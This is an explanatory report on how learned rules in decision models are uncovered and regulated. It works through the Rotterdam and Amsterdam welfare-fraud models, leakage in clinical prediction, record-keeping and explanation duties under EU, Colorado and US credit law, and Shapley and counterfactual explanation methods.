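From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, whether deliberately or by mistake. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores, sometimes with home visits, and people could lose their benefits over even small errors. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and the code that built it. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but it sent Lighthouse charts of the data in a file whose source code turned out to contain the real records.

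The model combined 315 inputs in 500 decision trees, so nobody could understand it by reading it. The journalists tested it instead. To find the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for every other input. They also compared the actual men and women in the unaltered data.

The two comparisons gave different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed only parenthood, people recorded as having one child were over-represented by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other facts that tend to go with having children. Gender showed the opposite pattern. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02. In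 an artificial dataset that the journalists built to resemble the real one, being a woman raised a person's score, but the model flagged men slightly more often, so a check of selection rates would not have revealed the disadvantage to women.

The biggest concern was language, which was the subject of about 20 inputs. When the journalists changed all the inputs on language proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. Among people on welfare in the Netherlands, proficiency in Dutch is a fairly strong proxy for ethnic background.

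The city did not need any of this to decide to stop using the model. Its own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the test results for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's code included a script to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had identified fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination, which can be done from a list of inputs. According to an account of the investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of its data could bias the results. The journalists received the model in autumn 2022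 at the earliest.

Inspection therefore measured a danger that was already known, and separated the effect of an input from the effects of everything correlated with it. The journalists could show that the model gave higher scores to young people, women and people with poor Dutch, but they could not show whether it was wrong about them more often, because the city would not release the outcomes of past investigations. Some of the altered profiles they tested were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and a model's response to such a case may mean little.

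Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out new welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, which later examined this model as well, the city chose an additive model, much like the one Caruana's team used for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and did not use gender, nationality or age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. A council representing benefit recipients wanted it stopped.

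The city then ran the model on past applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. These were the results by citizenship.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
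| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city had decided to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and women.

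To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and among the others it did the reverse. This removed most of the difference on the test applications. But on live applications in the summer of 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped it that November.

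Anyone with access to Smart Check could read how each input affected the score, but both times the error rates revealed the bias. This is not surprising, because nationality was not an input. A graph can show that having many registered addresses raises the score, but finding out which applicants have many addresses requires data on people. Reading the model also did not explain why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports could attribute the large number of false alarms to a threshold that was too low, but it had no such explanation for the reversal. Its figures also call for caution, because the city ran the tests itself for privacy reasons and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

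### Notes that gave the answer away

Hospitals would like to know a day ahead which beds will come free. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after planned spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 stays at one academic hospital, 438 of which ended the day after surgery. To keep later information out of the model's input, they excluded notes written on or after the day before discharge, but kept notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day.

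They then used an attribution method, which estimates how much each word in a note raises or lowers the prediction. Words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the strongest signs of a next-day discharge. The notes were old enough to pass the filter, but staff had already written their plans in them. One example in the paper is "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". A model that relies on this phrase repeats a decision that someone on the ward has more or less made.

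The team masked such words in the training notes and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged, so any change in the results had to come from what the model had learned. The model's AUC fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85. It caught 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%, but when it predicted one it was right 66% of the time, up from 61%. Its probabilities also became more accurate, as the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0) fell from 0.093 to 0.071. A model that used only coded data, such as procedures and demographics, beat both versions with an AUC of 0.95.

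These changes are hard to interpret. The team did not mask random words for comparison, so the gains may have little to do with discharge words in particular. Another attribution method might have picked out other words, the masks themselves may act as a signal, and a model can sometimes predict a masked word from the rest of the sentence. The filter may also leak information about length of stay, because it depends on the date of discharge. As described, it would include notes from several days after surgery for patients who stayed a week, although elsewhere the paper describes the inputs as notes from the day of surgery. If later notes were included, the model could use them to identify long stays, even with discharge words masked.

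Another paper by the same team, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (February 2026), reports a more drastic effect. Its models used both notes and coded data. After masking, three of the four no longer predicted a next-day discharge for anyone at the usual cut-off of 50%, although they still ranked patients well. But predicting a longer stay for everyone was right for 96% of patients in the masked results, so only about 4% can have gone home the next day, compared with 22% in the results before masking. Because the groups of patients differed so much, it is unclear how much of the change was due to masking. The test set had only 88 next-day discharges. If the study of notes alone had the same number, its drop from 68% to 57% amounts to about ten patients.

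An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the reliance on these words, because the test notes contain them too. Attribution added evidence that the model relied on them, but it may not have been necessary to find them. The team masked a word only if it had a high attribution score and was on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand, so the procedure could remove only clues they had already thought of. Someone who read a few dozen notes while asking what the staff already knew would probably have found the same phrases.

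Whether this is a fault depends on what the hospital wants from the model. A model that combines every ward's plans may be useful to a bed manager forecasting for the whole building, but a doctor who wants to know which patients are fit to leave learns nothing from a model that repeats the doctor's own note. Cho and colleagues accept that some of the words they masked may reflect legitimate planning, and that they can't identify which ones with their method.

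### How typical are these cases?

Inspections that find nothing wrong usually go unpublished, so these cases can't show what share of models have such faults, or how often reading a rule turns up anything useful. Access also affected which models became known. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and chose Rotterdam mainly because it handed over the most, not because its model was unusual. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), Feathers notes that even in Rotterdam, key information reached reporters by accident. Cities that refused may have had better or worse models. Obermeyer's team could explain the bias it found only because it had the model's inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely get.

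We have a better estimate of how common one kind of fault is, because the researchers started from the published literature rather than a known failure. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined published models that predict patients' outcomes during their current hospital stay. They found that 40.2% used diagnostic codes, which hospitals finalise only after the patient has left. To see how much this matters, they trained models to predict death in hospital from such codes, using data on 180,640 patients. The models were highly accurate, but the most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care, which come too late to be useful for a prediction.

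The code for brain death stood out once the researchers ranked the inputs by importance, but anyone who has the list of inputs and knows when staff record each one could find the underlying mistake without a model. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026), an audit of models that screen for autism, describes a fault that can also be found without a model. In the public datasets it examined, a questionnaire score determines whether a person counts as likely to be autistic, and many models take the answers to that questionnaire as inputs. These models can reach very high accuracy by learning to add up the score.

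## What does the law require to be recorded and explained?

The journalists needed nearly two years and an accidental disclosure to examine Rotterdam's welfare model. Few people who lose a job or a loan because of a model can investigate on that scale, so what they can find out depends on what the law makes organisations record and explain. The European Union and the United States impose many such duties. Most concern how an organisation built and used its model, and some require it to give reasons for a single decision. None of the duties described below requires an organisation to work out and record the whole rule its model learned.

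### What the EU's AI Act makes providers document

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's purpose, the provider's name, and the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions.

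One item comes close to requiring a description of the learned rule. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is built to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". To an engineer, a parameter is a number set by training, such as the six-borrower lender's *w* = 1.39, so the provider might have to describe what the learned numbers do. But the phrase appears in a list of design specifications, where it could just mean the criteria that the system takes into account. The hiring model's provider could then write that the model predicts job performance from a test score and career history. That description fits both Rule A, which ignores career gaps, and Rule B, which ignores test scores.

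The duty to record what a system optimises for is clearer and could be quite useful. Under it, the records for the American hospital model would have shown that it predicted cost, and an inspector could have asked why. But recording the objective would not have revealed that a pneumonia model had learned to associate asthma with low risk.

Article 18 requires providers to keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). The list of what they must keep does not mention a working copy of the model, which is needed to test it later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends the option of filling in a simplified form to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million.

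Affected people have no right to see the documentation. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request it through the national authority that supervises the Act. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone broke fundamental rights law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system, under a paragraph of Article 77 that the amendment did not change. Testers could then change a career gap in the input and see whether the output changes, much as the journalists varied Rotterdam's inputs. This is probably the Act's best way to uncover a rule the model has learned, but someone must already suspect a problem, and a public body must choose to pursue it.

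### Logs with no required contents

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system after its release, and monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article sets no minimum contents for hiring or credit models. The employer's log entry on the rejected applicant with a career gap would presumably comply, but a provider might argue that a record of faults, updates and average scores is enough to monitor the system. An investigator with only that record could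 not reconstruct the applicant's case and test what would have happened without the gap. Technical standards may eventually settle what these logs must contain.

Logs also have a much shorter minimum retention period than the documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records they hold under financial law.

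Suppose an employer rejects someone in January, and she first suspects the model in September. The general description of the model should still be on file, but the record of what it did with her application may be gone. She could argue that the six-month retention period is only a minimum and that records of hiring decisions should be kept longer because people often take time to complain, but winning that argument wouldn't restore a record the employer had already deleted.

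### A right to an explanation before the records

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. The right covers the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision".

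An employer whose model has learned Rule B could reply that a screening tool recommended rejection, a recruiter agreed, and the main element was the applicant's overall profile. Whether that is enough depends on how one reads "main elements". BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of European consumer organisations, asks for much more. BEUC argues that people should learn which data the system used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome, so that they can recognise a violation of their rights. To meet that standard, the employer would have to find out that the career gap decided the case. BEUC wants official guidelines on the point because it fears the right could otherwise become a formality.

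The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both this right and the record-keeping duties. The European Union then postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Those sections contain the duties to write documentation, keep logs and give deployers information about the system. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its date did not change. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the right to an explanation applies sixteen months before the duties to keep records that could support one.

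Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by summer 2026 only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point.

The delay also postpones deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. People need to know this to use their right to an explanation. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant may have a right under the Act to an explanation but no right under it to know that a model was used. BEUC also hopes that explanations will help people spot breaches of the rules on data quality and human oversight, but most of those rules don't apply yet either.

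In practice, the gap may be smaller than it looks from the dates. A deployer can hardly explain a decision without some record of it, so Article 86 already gives careful organisations a reason to keep logs. But an organisation that keeps none can say it has nothing to consult, and for now it may not be breaching the Act's logging rules.

Even with good logs, people may disagree about what an explanation should contain. Mahale simulated an AI agent that reaches a decision in four steps, one of which retrieves information that a later step acts on. One method of identifying the responsible step picked the later step in all 60 runs. Another picked the retrieval in 52 runs and the later step in the other 8. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because one method identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable and the other identifies the step whose action made the difference.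 A reader could not tell from the records that the Act requires which of the two a provider had identified.

### Systems already in use

The amended Article 111 exempts many existing systems. For a high-risk system on the market before the postponed duties start, the Act applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. If such a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

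A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, states that whether the new requirements apply depends on when the first unit of a system was placed on the market. A vendor that sells a hiring model to one employer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same model to others for years without meeting those requirements.

It's also unclear whether retraining counts as a change in design. Suppose the vendor retrains its model every year on new records but keeps the same inputs and model type. The model might switch from Rule A to Rule B, yet an engineer could reasonably call the design unchanged. If regulators agreed, the system would keep its exemption even though it now rejected different people for different reasons.

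The exemption may also weaken the right to an explanation in Article 86. Article 111 limits when "this Regulation" applies to such systems, and does not confine that limit to the postponed sections. Read literally, it would exclude Article 86 for every system on the market before December 2027, including every system in use today. A deployer could also argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

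Lawmakers postponed three named sections but not Article 86, which counts against both arguments. If either argument is correct, they let the right begin to apply on a day when nobody could use it. But the literal reading of Article 111 is hard to dismiss, because the original Act had the same wording with an earlier date. Mahale treats the right as already applicable. A court might agree, but someone relying on Article 86 today can't count on that.

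### Explaining a credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that doesn't depend on these dates, entitles people in the EU to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives someone a right to an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified the older right in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as unable to pay. The company behind the check would not explain the result, partly because it said its method was a trade secret. BEUC reports that the Court required a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles" that had actually produced the result.

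The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that a company might tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. To do this, the company has to know how changing an input affects its model's output. The six-borrower lender, for example, could tell an applicant that her estimated risk of default was two thirds, and that it would have been one third without the employment gap.

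This ruling comes closest, among current EU rules, to requiring someone to know the rule a model has learned, but only as it applies to one person's case. The applicant would learn that the gap mattered in her case, but not how the model treats everyone else.

A company also can't withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court may therefore learn more about the model than the applicant does, which fits its role as a forum in Bovens's sense.

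The GDPR right's main limit is that it covers only automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer weighs the score with other factors and makes the actual decision, the right probably doesn't apply. Article 86 isn't limited to automated decisions, so it could help many people the GDPR right doesn't cover. BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning should also guide Article 86, since both laws require meaningful explanations.

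The July 2026 amendment left the GDPR right unchanged but widened an exception for sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do. This could help cities like Rotterdam and Amsterdam, because testing outcomes by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity. But the wider exception does not require anyone to run such a test. An organisation that uses the data must also delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat the test.

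### Colorado's records and notices

Most American states have no general law on automated decisions. Colorado passed one in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers tools whose output materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Unlike New York City's law on hiring tools, it doesn't require bias testing.

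In Colorado, a developer (the state's term for a provider) must tell deployers what its tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. The developer must also notify them of material updates and keep records, including version identifiers and changelogs, for three years. The definition of an update includes changes to "model parameters" that are likely to affect the output materially. Retraining that turned Rule A into Rule B would therefore appear in the changelog, whereas in the EU it might not count as a change in design. But the developer could simply record that version 4 replaced version 3, without describing what either version had learned.

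For three years after each decision, deployers must keep whatever records they reasonably need to show that they complied. These "may include" versions and changelogs, which is weaker wording than the statute uses for developers. Still, three years is far better for a rejected applicant than the EU's six months.

If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell the person how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. From these details, an applicant whom Rule B rejected might learn that version 3 of a named product had used her work history, but not that her career gap decided the outcome. The attorney general must issue rules clarifying these notices by 1 January 2027, which could make them more informative.

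The learned rule comes in at a later stage, when the person asks for a human to review the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply defer to the tool. A reviewer who knows that a career gap was the main factor can ask whether it deserved that weight. This may be the most useful provision in the statute, but it has several weaknesses:

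- The deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- The reviewer has to have access to the principal factors, but the person who asked for the review has no express right to see them.
- Developers must give deployers instructions for human review and the information needed for the notices. The statute doesn't expressly require them to supply the principal factors, and it protects source code, model weights and trade secrets.

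People can also ask a deployer to correct wrong personal data, but the deployer has no duty to correct predictions or scores. For example, someone can have a gap removed from their record if it never happened, but if the gap is real and they think it should not matter, they have to rely on the review.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violator usually gets 60 days to fix the violation before enforcement begins, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee. Individuals can still sue under existing discrimination law, which allows courts to hold both developers and deployers liable.

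The statute might not have covered some of the models in the previous section either. It exempts most health-care organisations that are subject to federal privacy law, except when they act as employers, so it would probably not cover a hospital that used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care. It also excludes some fraud-prevention technologies, and that exclusion might apply to a model like Rotterdam's.

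### The reasons a lender must give

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The lender must keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months.

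Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored. Accepted methods for choosing them include comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| | Income | Debts | Employment record |
|---|---|---|---|
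| Points for this applicant | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Average for all applicants | 29 | 24 | 14 |

The applicant is furthest behind on her employment record under the first method, by 15 points, followed by debts at 8. The order is reversed under the second method, with debts at 14 points and her employment record at 9. The lender would probably list both, so the choice of method would matter little here. It could matter a lot with hundreds of inputs, because the two methods might produce different top reasons, and the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

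Both methods assume that the model gives each factor its own points. An additive model roughly does this, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees does not. A lender using such a model needs another way to divide a score among the inputs, and the accuracy of its notices depends on how well that works.

Regulation B therefore requires lenders to find out something about the learned rule every time they refuse someone. But the commentary doesn't require them to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. She might learn that her employment record was a problem, but not how much a gap in it raises the estimated risk.

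The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied it to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, the bureau said that lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to identify the specific reasons for a decision. In 2023, it warned them against choosing the closest item on its sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Circulars are policy statements and don't bind lenders. The duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B itself and would remain if both circulars were withdrawn.

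Colorado allows a lender to use its Regulation B notice as the state notice too, if it also meets the state's requirements. A credit applicant in Colorado will therefore be able to learn both the main reasons for a decision and the tool's role in it, while the state's hiring notice covers only the tool's role.

### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had shaped how American banks check their models. The new guidance, SR 26-2, was published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

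The new guidance advises banks to check whether a model is "conceptually sound" by reviewing its design, assumptions and data. For some models, it suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. Interpretability measures are ways to find out how a model uses its inputs, while benchmarking compares its results with another model's. Benchmarking Rule B against Rule A would show a bank that they give different results for some applicants, but the bank would still have to investigate why.

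Banks often buy models from vendors that will not share the code or the data. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand such a model's design, development data and performance. It also describes keeping a model inventory as common practice and documentation as helpful, but does not specify what these records must contain or how long banks must keep them.

The guidance is advisory, so a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because both are changing fast. They planned instead to ask the public for information on banks' use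 of AI.

The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If two credit models are equally profitable, a bank might see little reason to care that one relies on employment gaps, unless the bank expects lawsuits or a change in the pattern of defaults. Checks designed to protect a bank from losses can reveal a rule that a model has learned, but may not address what a rejected applicant would want to know.

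### The duties compared

| Source of the duty | Who must keep or explain what | For how long | Who may see it | Does it cover the learned rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation (from December 2027) | Provider keeps technical documentation | 10 years from market launch | National authorities, and rights bodies on request | In outline at most |
| AI Act, logs (from December 2027) | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control | At least 6 months | National authorities | No |
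| AI Act, Article 86 (from August 2026) | Deployer explains the system's role and the decision's main elements | No period set | Affected person | Possibly, for one decision |
| GDPR | Organisation explains how an automated decision came about | No period set | Affected person; authority or court if there are trade secrets | Yes, for one decision |
| Colorado, developers (from January 2027) | Developer keeps versions, changelogs and update notices | 3 years from each record's creation | Deployers receive the notices; attorney general | No, only that the model changed |
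| Colorado, deployers (from January 2027) | Deployer keeps proof of compliance and notifies the person | 3 years from the decision | Affected person sees the notice; attorney general | Only the principal factors, for the human reviewer |
| Regulation B | Lender keeps application records and gives specific reasons | 25 months for consumer credit | Applicant sees the reasons; regulators | Main factors in one refusal |
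| SR 26-2 | Bank documents and checks its models, as advice only | No period set | Bank staff and supervisors | Optional |

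## Can explanation methods or simpler models show what was learned?

An American lender must name its main reasons whenever it refuses an applicant, even if its model combines hundreds of decision trees that nobody can read. The lender can use a separate method to extract reasons from the model after training, which is called post hoc explanation, or it can use an interpretable model, which a person can read in full. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on post hoc explanations and how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing an interpretable model.

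Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, separate methods that explain what a model has learned overall from methods that explain why it produced a particular output. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, explain particular outputs. They suit a letter telling an applicant why they were refused, but a regulator who wants to know the model's general rule has to piece it together from many such explanations.

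LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation, and they hold only for people similar to that applicant. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the input features.

### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Researchers apply them to models by treating the inputs as players and the output as the winnings. Suppose an investigator fixes an applicant's details one at a time and notes how the model's average output changes at each step. The change depends on which details came earlier, so the investigator averages over every possible order. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues write it in *True to the Model or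 True to the Data?* (2020), the value of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ_R [*v*(*S*_R ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*_R)]

Here *M* is the number of inputs, *R* runs through all *M*! orders of the inputs, and *S*_R is the set of inputs that come before *i* in order *R*. The function *v*(*S*) gives the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary. The Shapley values of all the inputs always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output.

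The hiring example has only two inputs, so the Shapley calculation is short. Rule B invites everyone without a career gap, but it rejects the applicant who scored 82 and has a gap. If an invitation counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, that applicant's output is 0. Rule B invites 500 of the 1,000 applicants, so the average output is 0.50. The two Shapley values must add up to the applicant's output minus the average, which is −0.50.

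The investigator still has to decide how to vary the other inputs. They can draw them independently, from the whole pool of applicants, or conditionally, from applicants who share the details already fixed. The two options differ when only a high score is fixed, because half of all applicants have no gap, compared with 400 of the 500 high scorers.

| Inputs fixed so far | Average output, independent draws | Average output, conditional draws |
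|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High score | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Career gap | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With independent draws, fixing the gap lowers the average by 0.50 whether it is fixed first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.50. Fixing the score does not change the average in either order, so its value is 0. With conditional draws, fixing the gap lowers the average by 0.50 if it is fixed first and by 0.80 if it is fixed second, so its value is the mean, −0.65. Fixing the score raises the average by 0.30 if it is fixed first and does not change it if it is fixed second, so its value is +0.15, even though Rule B never uses the score.

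### What each version answers

Independent draws show how the model responds when someone changes an input and leaves the rest alone, while conditional draws show how much an observer can learn about the output from an input. For example, an observer can learn something about Rule B's decisions from a high score, because high scorers seldom have gaps.

An auditor who saw +0.15 for the test score could wrongly conclude that the employer rewards good scores, and an applicant could waste money retaking the test. Under Rule A, which uses only the score, the same applicant gets an invitation, and conditional draws give +0.65 for the score and −0.15 for the gap. An auditor who saw those values might make the more serious mistake of accusing the employer of penalising career gaps when its model doesn't use them.

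Independent draws can also mislead, because they always give zero credit to an input that the model doesn't read, such as sex. An auditor could take that as proof that the model treats women no worse, even if career gaps are acting as a proxy for sex. Conditional draws can reveal such a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional draws because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues add that an auditor can also find such proxies just by checking correlations.

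Another weakness of independent draws is that they can create people who could hardly exist, such as the pensioners with toddlers in the tests of Rotterdam's model. The software paper *shapr* (2025) argues for conditional draws partly because a model's output for such people has little practical relevance. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, one group of researchers recommends independent draws for almost every purpose, while another prefers conditional draws for risk management.

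Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and they recommend independent draws for explaining a refused loan. In their test on LendingClub loan data, applicants lowered their predicted risk much faster by changing the inputs that independent draws ranked highest. This result was almost inevitable because they used a logistic regression and changed each input to its average, and for such a model the independent Shapley value measures the exact effect of that change. But the recommendation is sensible, because an applicant who wants a different decision needs to know what the model responds to.

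An auditor could also ask for both versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between the inputs. For the applicant above, a simple split would attribute −0.50 of the gap's −0.65 to the model and −0.15 to the dependence, and all of the score's +0.15 to the dependence.

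An exact calculation is difficult for real models because it covers every set of inputs. The 315 inputs of Rotterdam's model form 2³¹⁵ sets, a number with 95 digits. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, but for others, software estimates the values from samples. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs with different samples can therefore produce different explanations for the same output of the same model. An organisation that keeps only the resulting chart may be unable to reproduce it.

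### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have changed the output. To find the smallest change, people look for a case *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from the real case *x*, provided the model gives *x*′ the desired output. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar approach, which is to tell people how different data would have led to a different result.

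Under Rule B, the explanation for the rejected applicant is that she would have had an interview if she had not had the gap. A single query can confirm this, with no averaging needed.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose how to measure distance. Under the rule that requires people with gaps to score at least 85, the applicant could have got an interview either by having no gap or by scoring three points more. Which change is smaller depends on how someone weighs a two-year gap against three points, and an employer worried about a lawsuit has a reason to mention only the points. The letter would then be true but would hide that gaps count.

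A counterfactual may also fit several rules. "You would have had an interview without the gap" is true under both Rule B and the rule with the 85 threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes explanations that can distinguish these rules by finding a set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. The gap alone guarantees rejection under Rule B, while the other rule requires both the gap and the score of 82. The explanation for Rule B also covers other applicants, because it implies that the rule rejects everyone with a gap. But confirming such an explanation for a model with hundreds of inputs means ruling out a vast number of combinations.

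*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies counterfactual testing to discrimination. Its method sorts inputs into proxies for protected traits and legitimate qualifications, changes the proxies, and flags any decision that changes with them. Ranking decisions by the size of their attributions failed to identify these cases. Someone still has to decide which inputs are proxies, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a career gap is a proxy or a qualification.

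### Methods that disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 American defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had rated as high or low risk.

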